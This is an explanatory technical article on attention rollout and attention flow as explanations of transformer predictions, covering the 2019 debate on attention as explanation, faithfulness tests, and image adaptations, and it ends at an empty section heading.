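# Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention rollout as explanations of transformer predictions

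## Attention maps and how explanations are tested

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a transformer's output. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer computes tables of weights called attention maps, and rollout multiplies these maps together across the layers. A later variant, gradient-weighted attention rollout, first scales each weight by its effect on one chosen output, so "cat" and "dog" can receive different explanations for the same photograph. Both methods assume that attention weights carry some information about why a model made its prediction, which researchers were already debating in 2019.

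### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. In text, each vector starts out as the representation of a token, which is a word or part of a word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied the architecture directly to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating the patches as tokens. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022), so a 224 by 224 image with P = 16 yields 196 patches.

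The layers then mix these vectors. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and the value is the content that passes between them. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

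softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Long vectors tend to produce large dot products, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, hence the division by √d. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of its row, so every row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix softmax(QKᵀ / √d) is the attention map.

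Take the input "dull film" with an extra token, CLS, in front. Suppose the scaled scores of the CLS query against the three keys are 0, 1.25 and −0.69. Their exponentials are 1.00, 3.49 and 0.50, and dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With invented weights for the other two rows, the map is:

| Token being updated | CLS | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
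| dull | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The attention output for CLS is therefore 0.2 times its own value vector, plus 0.7 times that of "dull", plus 0.1 times that of "film". The map shows these weights but not the value vectors. Even a weight of 0.7 adds almost nothing to the output if the value vector is close to zero.

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and attention map. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with d = 64, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. ViT-Base, a common image model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, according to *Teaching Matters* (2022). One photograph therefore produces 144 attention maps, each with 197 rows and 197 columns, one for each of the 196 patches and one for CLS.

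A residual connection adds the layer's input to the attention output, which carries each token's own content forward even where its attention weight on itself is small. A feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only way one token's content reaches another, which is a large part of why attention maps are appealing as a record of where information went. But that record is partial. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) points to studies that locate factual knowledge in the feed-forward networks of language models.

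For classification, a small output network takes the final vector of the CLS token and computes a logit (the score before the last softmax) for each class. Explaining a classification therefore means identifying which tokens supplied the content of that vector and which parts of that content changed the logit. An attention map gives some evidence about which tokens supplied the content, but it does not include the content's effect on the logit.

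### Attributions, gradients and relevance

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per token or patch, that divides the credit for a single output among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it for a function that returns one number, usually the logit of a chosen class. They distinguish it from a causal effect, which is how the output would change if someone intervened on a feature. It matters a good deal which quantity a method computes, because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

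The gradient of a target score with respect to a quantity is the rate at which the score changes as that quantity changes. If raising an attention weight by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02, the gradient is about 2. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives them for every input value and every attention weight. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives an attribution for that input, but the attributions need not add up to the score. For the score x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the gradients are 3 and 2, so each attribution is 6 and their total is 12, twice the score of 6. Attention involves the same kind of multiplication, between weights and values. Achtibat and colleagues also report that gradients in deep networks are noisy and that input-times-gradient scores poorly on tests of faithfulness.

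Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards. For a linear layer, the rule that Achtibat and colleagues use gives input i the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of output unit j, wⱼᵢ xᵢ is input i's contribution to that unit, zⱼ is the unit's total, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If z = 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the total is 10 and the contributions are 6 and 4, so a relevance of 5 splits into 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. These still add up to 5 because of the conservation rule, under which the relevance in every layer has the same total, apart from small amounts that ε and any constant terms absorb.

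The rule needed adapting for transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to transformers to measure the relevance of whole heads, but did not trace relevance back to the input tokens. Softmax is difficult to handle because it returns 1/N for each of N entries even when every input is zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a constant term. They warn that most variants that force exact conservation through the softmax can become numerically unstable.

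### The dispute of 2019

Before 2020, many researchers explained predictions by simply displaying the attention weights. The model had already computed these weights, so no backward pass was needed, and they looked like percentages. Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention, and Abnar and Zuidema describe visualising the weights as the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions.

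*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the practice of using attention weights as explanations. Most of its models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. A BiLSTM read the text in both directions, and a single attention layer then averaged the resulting vectors. The tasks included sentiment classification, diagnosis from hospital notes, question answering and inference between sentences.

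Their opening experiment compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in output after deleting the word (leave-one-out). If attention is faithful, the measures should rank words in roughly the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. On IMDB film reviews, attention's average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients fell to around 0.1.

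Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found them for a large share of examples. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the substitute on "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. They concluded that a heatmap presenting "waste" as the reason for the verdict is misleading. Altered weights did change the prediction in some cases, chiefly for patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where a few telling words seem to determine the prediction.

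Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the substitutions. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights for each text, independently of those parameters. This gave the search a lot of freedom, since an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights to adjust to reproduce one number. The existence of other weights that give the same prediction does not make the model's own weights meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

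They proposed four tests of their own, on binary classification only:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained models with attention fixed at equal weights. On AG News the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, barely moved (0.964 to 0.960), so that dataset cannot settle anything about attention. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight starting points to see how far attention varies anyway. For negative diabetes cases it varied a lot, which makes the substitutes found there less striking.
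- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB this network reached 0.905, against 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Such models exist, and on IMDB one matched the original's accuracy, but their attention usually diverged less than in the per-text search. Adversarial weights also made poor guides for the simpler network, with 0.700 on IMDB.

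The borrowed-weights result is good evidence that attention picks out useful words. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, because the test replaces the LSTM with another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that the trained adversaries partly support Jain and Wallace, and that anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction has reason to hesitate over attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theory on either side.

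Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was responsible for the low correlation between attention weights and gradients. Its vector at the position of "waste" already contains traces of other words, so the weight on that position doesn't apply to "waste" alone. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This finding carries over to transformers better than their main result does, because every transformer layer after the first receives inputs that earlier layers have already mixed. Rollout is meant to trace the weights back through that mixing.

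### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to score them

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having none. They also argue that nobody can measure faithfulness by comparing explanations with human annotations, because a model can be wrong, and a faithful account of a wrong prediction should differ from what an annotator would mark.

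Faithfulness cannot be measured directly, so researchers use removal tests. They rank tokens by attribution, remove them step by step and record the target score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the version for images, called pixel-flipping. The score should drop early when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and stay high for longer when the least relevant are removed first. Suppose removing one, two and three tokens leaves a class probability of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first order and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the second. The averages are 0.3 and 0.8, so the area between the curves, per step, is 0.5. A random ranking would give about zero on average.

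In practice, "removing" part of an input means replacing it, with a mean colour or a blur in images and with a placeholder token in text. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, which can lower the score even if the replaced part did not matter. *AttributionLab* (2023) simulated this in a controlled setting where the correct attribution was known, and found that removal tests agreed with it much less under these conditions. Some later studies therefore repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, as *MambaLIFT* (2026) does with mean colour and blur. Redundancy is another problem. If "awful" and "terrible" are each enough for a negative verdict, removing either one alone hardly changes the score, even if the ranking is good.

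Two further measures compare an attribution with a region that people have marked, such as the answer to a question within a passage. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scored token lies inside the marked answer. Intersection over union (IoU) takes the tokens that score above some threshold and divides the number that are also in the answer by the total number of tokens that are in either group. If a method highlights 12 tokens, including all 3 tokens of the answer, the IoU is 3/12, or 0.25.

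That same case counts as a full success for top-1 accuracy if the highest-scoring token is one of the three. The two measures can therefore give different results, as they do for gradient-weighted rollout on extractive question answering, where the model must copy its answer from a passage. IoU also depends on the threshold. A stricter cut-off that keeps 4 tokens, including the same 3, raises IoU to 0.75 even though the attribution is unchanged.

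Both measures assess plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, which affects how to interpret background noise, the attribution score that falls outside the marked region. An annotator marks the words that make up the answer, but the model may also have needed the question, or a name two sentences earlier, to find them. Attribution to those tokens lowers the IoU even when it is faithful.

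## Attention rollout and attention flow, 2020

In the first layer of a transformer, an attention weight on the third position is a weight on the third input token, because the tokens' vectors haven't been mixed yet. The layer then replaces the vector at each position with a blend of several. When the second layer puts a high weight on the third position, it draws on that blend, and the weight alone isn't enough to determine how much of the blend came from the third token. Each later layer mixes the vectors again. Abnar and Zuidema wanted to convert attention to positions into attention to the input tokens.

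They took the problem from Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), who had measured this mixing in the language model BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. A word's contribution to its own position shrinks steadily with depth, although it usually remains the largest. They could still recover the original word from most vectors deep in the model, though less reliably in the later layers. They also list a dozen studies, including the original transformer paper, that treated attention between positions as attention between words without checking that assumption.

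Abnar and Zuidema illustrate the problem with a small transformer that reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", and the plural "cabinets" is a distractor. In the upper layers, the CLS token spreads its attention almost evenly, which would suggest that every word matters equally. In a blog post on attention flow, Abnar (2020) points to a route through the lower layers. In layer 1, the position of the missing verb attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3, CLS attends mostly to the position of the verb. Information about "key" can therefore reach CLS in two steps, but the layer-3 attention map shows only the second.

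### Adding the residual connection

Let V₁ be the matrix of input vectors, one row per token, and V₂ the matrix after one layer. Let W be the layer's attention map, averaged over its heads. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as

V₂ = V₁ + WV₁ = (W + I)V₁

The lone V₁ is the residual connection. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Each row of W adds up to 1, and so does each row of I, so the rows of W + I add up to 2. Dividing by 2 gives

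A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Under this formula, half of each new vector comes from the position's own old vector and half comes through attention. A weight of 0.2 on another token becomes 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on the token itself becomes 0.6. The even split follows from the algebra, and nobody measured it in a model. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward network and the learned matrices that transform each vector before attention averages it. It treats a layer as if it only averaged vectors, and everything that follows depends on that approximation.

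### Multiplying the layers

If V₂ = A₁V₁ and V₃ = A₂V₂, then V₃ = A₂A₁V₁. The product A₂A₁ expresses the vectors after two layers as weighted averages of the input vectors. Attention rollout continues this product up to the layer of interest:

Ã₁ = A₁, and Ãₗ = AₗÃₗ₋₁ for every later layer l

Each later layer's matrix multiplies the earlier ones from the left. Each A has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1, and so does the product. The CLS row of the final product can therefore be read as a set of shares, one for each input token.

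Suppose a two-layer model receives three tokens, CLS, a and b. Only the CLS row of layer 2's attention matrix matters here, because the classifier receives only the final CLS vector.

| Layer and position | Raw weights W on (CLS, a, b) | Mixed weights A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, a | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
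| Layer 1, b | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 |

Content from token a can reach the final CLS vector through the CLS position (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), its own position (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or b's position (0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045). The weights of these three paths add up to 0.315. The same sum for b is 0.06 + 0.005 + 0.24 = 0.305, and for CLS it is 0.36 + 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.38. The rollout row is therefore (0.38, 0.315, 0.305).

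In the raw attention of layer 2, b has three times the weight of a, but after rollout a has slightly more weight than b. This is partly because position b already contained some of a by layer 2, but mainly because CLS had taken in much more of a than of b in layer 1, and its residual connection carried that forward.

Each entry of a rollout matrix is a sum of this kind, taken over all paths between one input token and one output position. A path picks one position at each intermediate level, and its score is the product of the weights along it. With n tokens and d layers (d was the vector length in the attention formula but is the number of layers from here on), there are nᵈ⁻¹ such paths. Ten tokens and six layers give 100,000. Matrix multiplication computes each sum without listing the paths.

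Expanding the product shows what the identity matrix does:

A₂A₁ = ¼(I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁)

Rollout over two layers is the average of four maps: one with no attention, one with attention in layer 1 only, one with attention in layer 2 only, and one with attention in both. Token a scores 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.46 in these maps, which again averages to 0.315. With d layers there are 2ᵈ equally weighted maps. The map with no attention gives each token a fixed share of 1/2ᵈ in its own row, which is a quarter for two layers but under 2% for six. Abnar and Zuidema noticed this in their plots, where the bright diagonal from the residual connections fades towards the top of the model.

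### Attention flow

Their other method, attention flow, uses the same graph of positions and mixed weights but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that an edge can carry. An input token's score is the largest total amount that can flow between it and the final CLS position when no edge exceeds its capacity and every position in between passes on exactly as much as it receives. This is the maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

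A path can carry only as much as its weakest edge. The path from CLS through CLS to a has weights 0.6 and 0.3, so it carries 0.3, where rollout multiplies the two and gets 0.18. In the two-layer example the paths to a given token share no edges, so their amounts simply add up:

| Input token | Raw attention, layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.315 | 0.55 |
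| b | 0.6 | 0.305 | 0.45 |

The algorithm computes each token's flow score separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. The scores therefore add up to 1.70 and are not shares of a total. In deeper models, paths to the same token overlap, and adding their amounts would exceed the capacity of the edges they share. If two paths could each carry 0.3 but both run through one edge of capacity 0.3, together they deliver only 0.3. Finding the maximum total flow then requires a search.

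That search takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity as O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow. The rollout figure fits computing a single row, which takes one multiplication of a row by an n × n matrix per layer; the full matrix takes longer. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow. For an image model with 12 layers and 197 tokens, d·n² is about 466,000 and d²·n⁴ is about 217 billion. These are bounds on growth, not running times, and the gap is smaller on short texts. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed both on one ten-word sentence and needed 0.154 seconds for rollout and 2.301 for flow, though their version of flow differs from the original by omitting the identity matrix and letting flow start from every final position. For larger models, Metzger, Siber and colleagues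 (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed", which saves time but gives only an approximate answer.

Attention flow also has a theoretical defence, though it needed correction. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players by giving each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treated the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow as the payoff. They argued that each token's outflow is then its Shapley value, and that raw attention and rollout can't be Shapley values for any payoff. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

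In a counterexample from Metzger and colleagues, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone can use all of that capacity, so what one adds depends on whether the other is already there. An algorithm that computes one flow for the whole network may assign the full 0.5 to one token or split it between them, and both answers are optimal. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the same ambiguity in real models, where two equivalent ways of building the network gave different scores for every sentence they tried.

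Computing the flow separately for each token avoids this, because the size of a maximum flow is unique even when its route isn't. Metzger and colleagues do this and define the payoff as the sum of the separate results. The scores are then Shapley values, though they call the correspondence trivial. I would treat it as weak evidence of faithfulness, since the payoff is an amount of attention and not the model's prediction.

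### The verb-number experiment

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main test on the verb-number model, which has 6 layers with 8 heads each and uses 128-dimensional vectors. It classifies 96% of sentences correctly. The task suits this test because grammar determines which word should matter.

They compared each method with two other measures of importance. One was blanking, in which they replaced a single token with the placeholder UNK and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. The other was the gradient with respect to the input. For each of 2,000 test sentences they computed the rank correlation between the CLS row and each measure. The averages, with CLS rows from every layer, were:

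| Method | Compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Blanking | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | Blanking | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | Blanking | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention | Gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
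| Flow | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with blanking far better than raw attention does (0.71 and 0.70 against 0.29). They also agree better with gradients, but by a smaller margin (0.54 and 0.61 against 0.46). In the middle layers, raw attention has no useful relation to either measure, as one would expect if the weights there apply to blends.

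In the first column, raw attention in layer 1 reaches 0.69 with blanking and 0.53 with gradients, almost exactly what rollout achieves after six layers. This supports the diagnosis, because layer 1 is the only layer where positions and words coincide. But it weakens the case for rollout, since displaying layer 1 would have worked about as well on this model without any multiplication. Raw attention in the last layer was an easy baseline to beat. Still, nobody could have known in advance that layer 1 would do so well, and its CLS row can't include a route that runs through another position first.

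In the same column, rollout's correlation with blanking at layer 1 is only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw attention, although the two differ there only by the identity matrix. On the CLS row, mixing in the identity halves the weight of every word and raises only the weight of CLS, so the order of the words stays the same. If the published scores follow the published formula, the whole drop must come from CLS moving up the ranking. Part of rollout's later rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may then come from the identity term fading with depth rather than from better tracing of the words. Leaving CLS out of the ranking would have shown whether it does.

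Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable than rollout. In the last layer, flow does better only in the comparison with gradients, though it reaches its plateau by layer 3 or 4 in both comparisons. They attribute the difference to how strict the methods are. Rollout passes content on in exact proportion to the attention weights, but those weights only roughly approximate what the model does, so the precision doesn't make the result more accurate. Flow computes the maximum that could have got through. It tends to spread its scores over a group of tokens, while rollout concentrates them on fewer.

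Two of their example sentences are worth a closer look. In both, the capital letters are tags that stand in for nouns:

- "the article on NNP large systems": the model correctly predicts a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" flips its answer. Rollout and flow both give high scores to "article", but also to the distracting plural "systems".
- "here the NNS differ in that the female": the model gets this one wrong. Both methods give a high score to the plural noun NNS, which is not the subject of the missing verb. Replacing it with a singular noun flips the prediction.

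The misclassified sentence is the better evidence because the substitution shows that the model depended on NNS. A grammarian wouldn't have marked NNS, so a plausible map would have missed it. In the other sentence, a high score for "systems" could mean that the word made a plural verb more likely, or that the model processed the word but discounted it. Neither method can distinguish these cases, because attention weights are never negative and aren't specific to a class.

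### Larger models

The advantage almost disappears on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment in the film-review sentences of SST-2. Over 100 sentences, the average last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Each average has a reported spread of about 0.2. If that is the variation between sentences, each average is uncertain by about 0.02, and the gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 are weak evidence of a real difference. Abnar and Zuidema describe all three correlations as very low and the improvement as slight. They report no blanking scores for this model.

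Abnar and Zuidema also tested how a 24-layer BERT fills in a missing pronoun, comparing the probabilities it gives to "his" and "her" with how much the masked position attends to each person. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", BERT gives "his" the higher probability. Rollout and flow both give more weight to "author" than to "Sara", while raw attention varies from layer to layer and ends up inconsistent with the prediction. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", BERT gives "her" the higher probability, but only flow gives more weight to Mary; raw attention and rollout give more to John. Abnar suggests that multiplying the weights, as rollout does, exaggerates differences between tokens, which can turn a small error in the approximation into a large one.

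Two sentences can't establish much, and the methods are judged against a guess about which words BERT should have attended to. A model might predict "her" by attending to John and ruling him out, and then rollout would give the faithful explanation. Blanking out each name in turn and measuring how the two probabilities change would have been a more direct check.

A later comparison of rollout with raw attention reached the opposite result. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht used BERT models fine-tuned on five text classification datasets. They masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability, where a larger drop means the method ranked the tokens better.

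| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow (their variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Rollout does worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB, and the same is true when the lowest-scored tokens are masked first. Masking many tokens at once changes the input more than blanking one does, and it may produce inputs the model has never seen. Still, this removal test uses larger models and ordinary tasks, and its results don't support the idea that rollout generally improves on raw attention.

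### What agreement with blanking and gradients establishes

Blanking measures how the model responds when the input changes, so a high correlation with blanking scores is some evidence that an explanation is faithful. In the verb-number model, rollout probably ranks tokens by their effect on the prediction much better than the last layer's weights do. But this model is a favourable case for blanking, because it has one narrow task and a single noun usually determines the answer.

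Blanking is a less trustworthy reference when representations are redundant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that two interchangeable representations would both score zero. An attribution that correctly credited both would therefore score lower. The rank correlation also counts every token equally, so a method could rank the two decisive words first and still get a mediocre score because it misordered ten others that hardly matter.

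Gradients are an even weaker reference, because they measure how sensitive the score is to an input, while rollout estimates how much content that input supplied. There is no particular reason to expect the two to agree, so neither the low figures for DistilBERT nor the higher ones for the verb-number model prove whether rollout is right.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, made this objection in general form and named Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation among the practices they were criticising. They compared rollout on DistilBERT with five attribution methods:

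- LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a blank input to the real one
- DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate Shapley values by building on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively

They used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which usually gives lower values than the one in the 2020 paper. On SST-2, rollout's agreement with the five methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, but the five agreed with each other hardly any better. The correlation was 0.06 between LIME and DeepLIFT, and 0.05 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Only pairs built on the same technique came near 0.5. On IMDB, DeepLIFT agreed more with rollout (0.25) than with LIME (0.07).

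If the references disagree this much, a method's correlation with a reference depends mostly on which one the experimenter picked. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations, except where the true ranking is known. I think this goes slightly too far for blanking, which is at least an experiment on the model, but it seems right for gradients.

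### The simplifications

Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that their methods leave out a lot, and they advise caution in interpreting the scores. They used only attention weights so that the methods would work for any task or architecture that uses self-attention. Rollout assumes that layers combine token identities linearly, in proportion to those weights.

They also average the heads of each layer "for simplicity". Following each head separately through the whole model would introduce a different error, because each layer mixes the outputs of its heads. To study a single head, they propose multiplying its attention map by the rollout of the layers below it, whose heads are merged. All their experiments use encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. They warn that in decoders both methods would favour early tokens without a correction.

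For future work they suggest adjusting the attention weights with gradients, or replacing the raw weights with the "effective attention" of Brunner and colleagues. The second suggestion is based on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both average them to 2. With longer value vectors this takes more tokens, but Brunner and colleagues prove that it is generally possible once a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers. Those vectors have 64 numbers in BERT and would have 128/8 = 16 in the verb-number model, so that model's longer sentences could be affected too.

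Effective attention is what remains of the attention weights after removing the part that cancels out in the output. Brunner and colleagues found that its correlation with raw attention falls as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, it also lacks the large peak of attention on SEP, a token that marks the end of a sentence. Rollout built on raw weights counts that peak in full. Substituting effective attention for raw weights isn't straightforward because its weights can be negative. A negative weight can't be a capacity in attention flow, and a row that contains one can't be read as shares of a whole in rollout.

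## What is lost when attention maps are multiplied

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text, but researchers soon applied it to images. In October 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it in the paper that introduced the Vision Transformer to show which parts of an image the model had attended to. The method suits images well because the CLS row of the rollout matrix has one number per patch, so the numbers for a 14 by 14 grid of patches directly form a small heatmap.

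### Gildenblat's changes for images

Jacob Gildenblat tried to produce such heatmaps. His code repository dates from 29 December 2020, according to *Explainability for Vision Transformers*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. His README, *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, refers readers to a blog post. Another blog, letter-night (2024), reprinted what appears to be that post as *Explainability for Vision Transformers*.

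The post describes experiments with DeiT-Tiny, a small image model from Facebook with three heads per layer. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the CLS attention of one head outlined the plane well by layer 7. The head's attention then lost parts of the plane in one layer and recovered them in a later one. Residual connections preserve what CLS has already gathered, so a map of one layer could miss patches that the model had already used, which is a good reason to combine the layers. But the rollout maps were very noisy, with a lot of weight away from the plane, and the post proposes two changes.

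One was to replace the average over heads with the minimum or the maximum. Suppose three heads distribute CLS's attention over three patches as follows:

| | Dog | Grass | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Head 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Head 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

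The minimum keeps only what every head attends to, so head 3's attention to the grass disappears, while the maximum keeps whatever any head attends to. The post suggests that the minimum may give cleaner maps because it removes attention that the heads don't share.

The way heads are combined also changes how much of its own content each token is assumed to keep. The code adds the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, before it rescales each row to sum to 1. With the mean, each row of attention weights already sums to 1, so the identity supplies half of the rescaled row. Rows of minimum or maximum weights generally don't sum to 1, so the identity's share changes to 1/1.4, or 71%, with the minimum and 1/2.7, or 37%, with the maximum.

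The other change was to set a share of the attention weights to zero in every layer, which, according to the post, had a huge effect on the maps. Gildenblat's example in the README discards 90% of them. An attention map for 197 tokens has 38,809 entries, so about 3,900 remain, or 20 per row on average. Because the cut applies to the whole matrix rather than to each row separately, a row that spreads its attention thinly may lose all of its weights. That position then passes on only its own content.

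Gildenblat found that taking the maximum across attention heads worked best after he discarded the low attention weights. He judged this by looking at the heatmaps, and preferred settings that isolated the main object. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this makes the maps more plausible. Neither the README nor the post reports a removal test, so neither gives evidence that the cleaner maps are also more faithful.

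### Which weights the code discards

Published accounts differ on whether Gildenblat discarded the lowest weights or the highest. He describes the option in the README as filtering out the lowest attentions and keeping the strongest, and the reprinted post gives the same description. Achtibat and colleagues credit him with filtering out "excessively strong outlier activations", and the formula in their appendix sets a weight to zero if it lies above a chosen quantile.

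A copy of the code in *attn helper*, a file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, supports the README. Its class has the same name and options as Gildenblat's but was altered to use only late layers. The code calls a PyTorch function, set to return the smallest entries of a list instead of the largest, and changes those entries to zero. The only entry it never sets to zero is the weight of CLS on itself. Unless the line that selects the entries was also altered, Achtibat and colleagues have the direction reversed.

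The same setting therefore has nearly opposite effects in Gildenblat's code and in the formula. At 0.9, the code keeps only the top 10% of weights, while the formula deletes only those. At 1.0, the default used by Achtibat and colleagues, the formula deletes nothing, but Gildenblat's code would delete almost everything.

This matters only for their image results, because they left the threshold at 1.0 for language models. For images they searched between 0.90 and 1.00, and chose 0.90 for plain rollout on one large Vision Transformer and 0.95 on another. If their code follows their formula, those rollout maps are missing their strongest weights, and the scores do not measure the version Gildenblat recommended. This would not necessarily have made rollout look worse than the original method, because they could have chosen 1.00.

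### What the maps leave out

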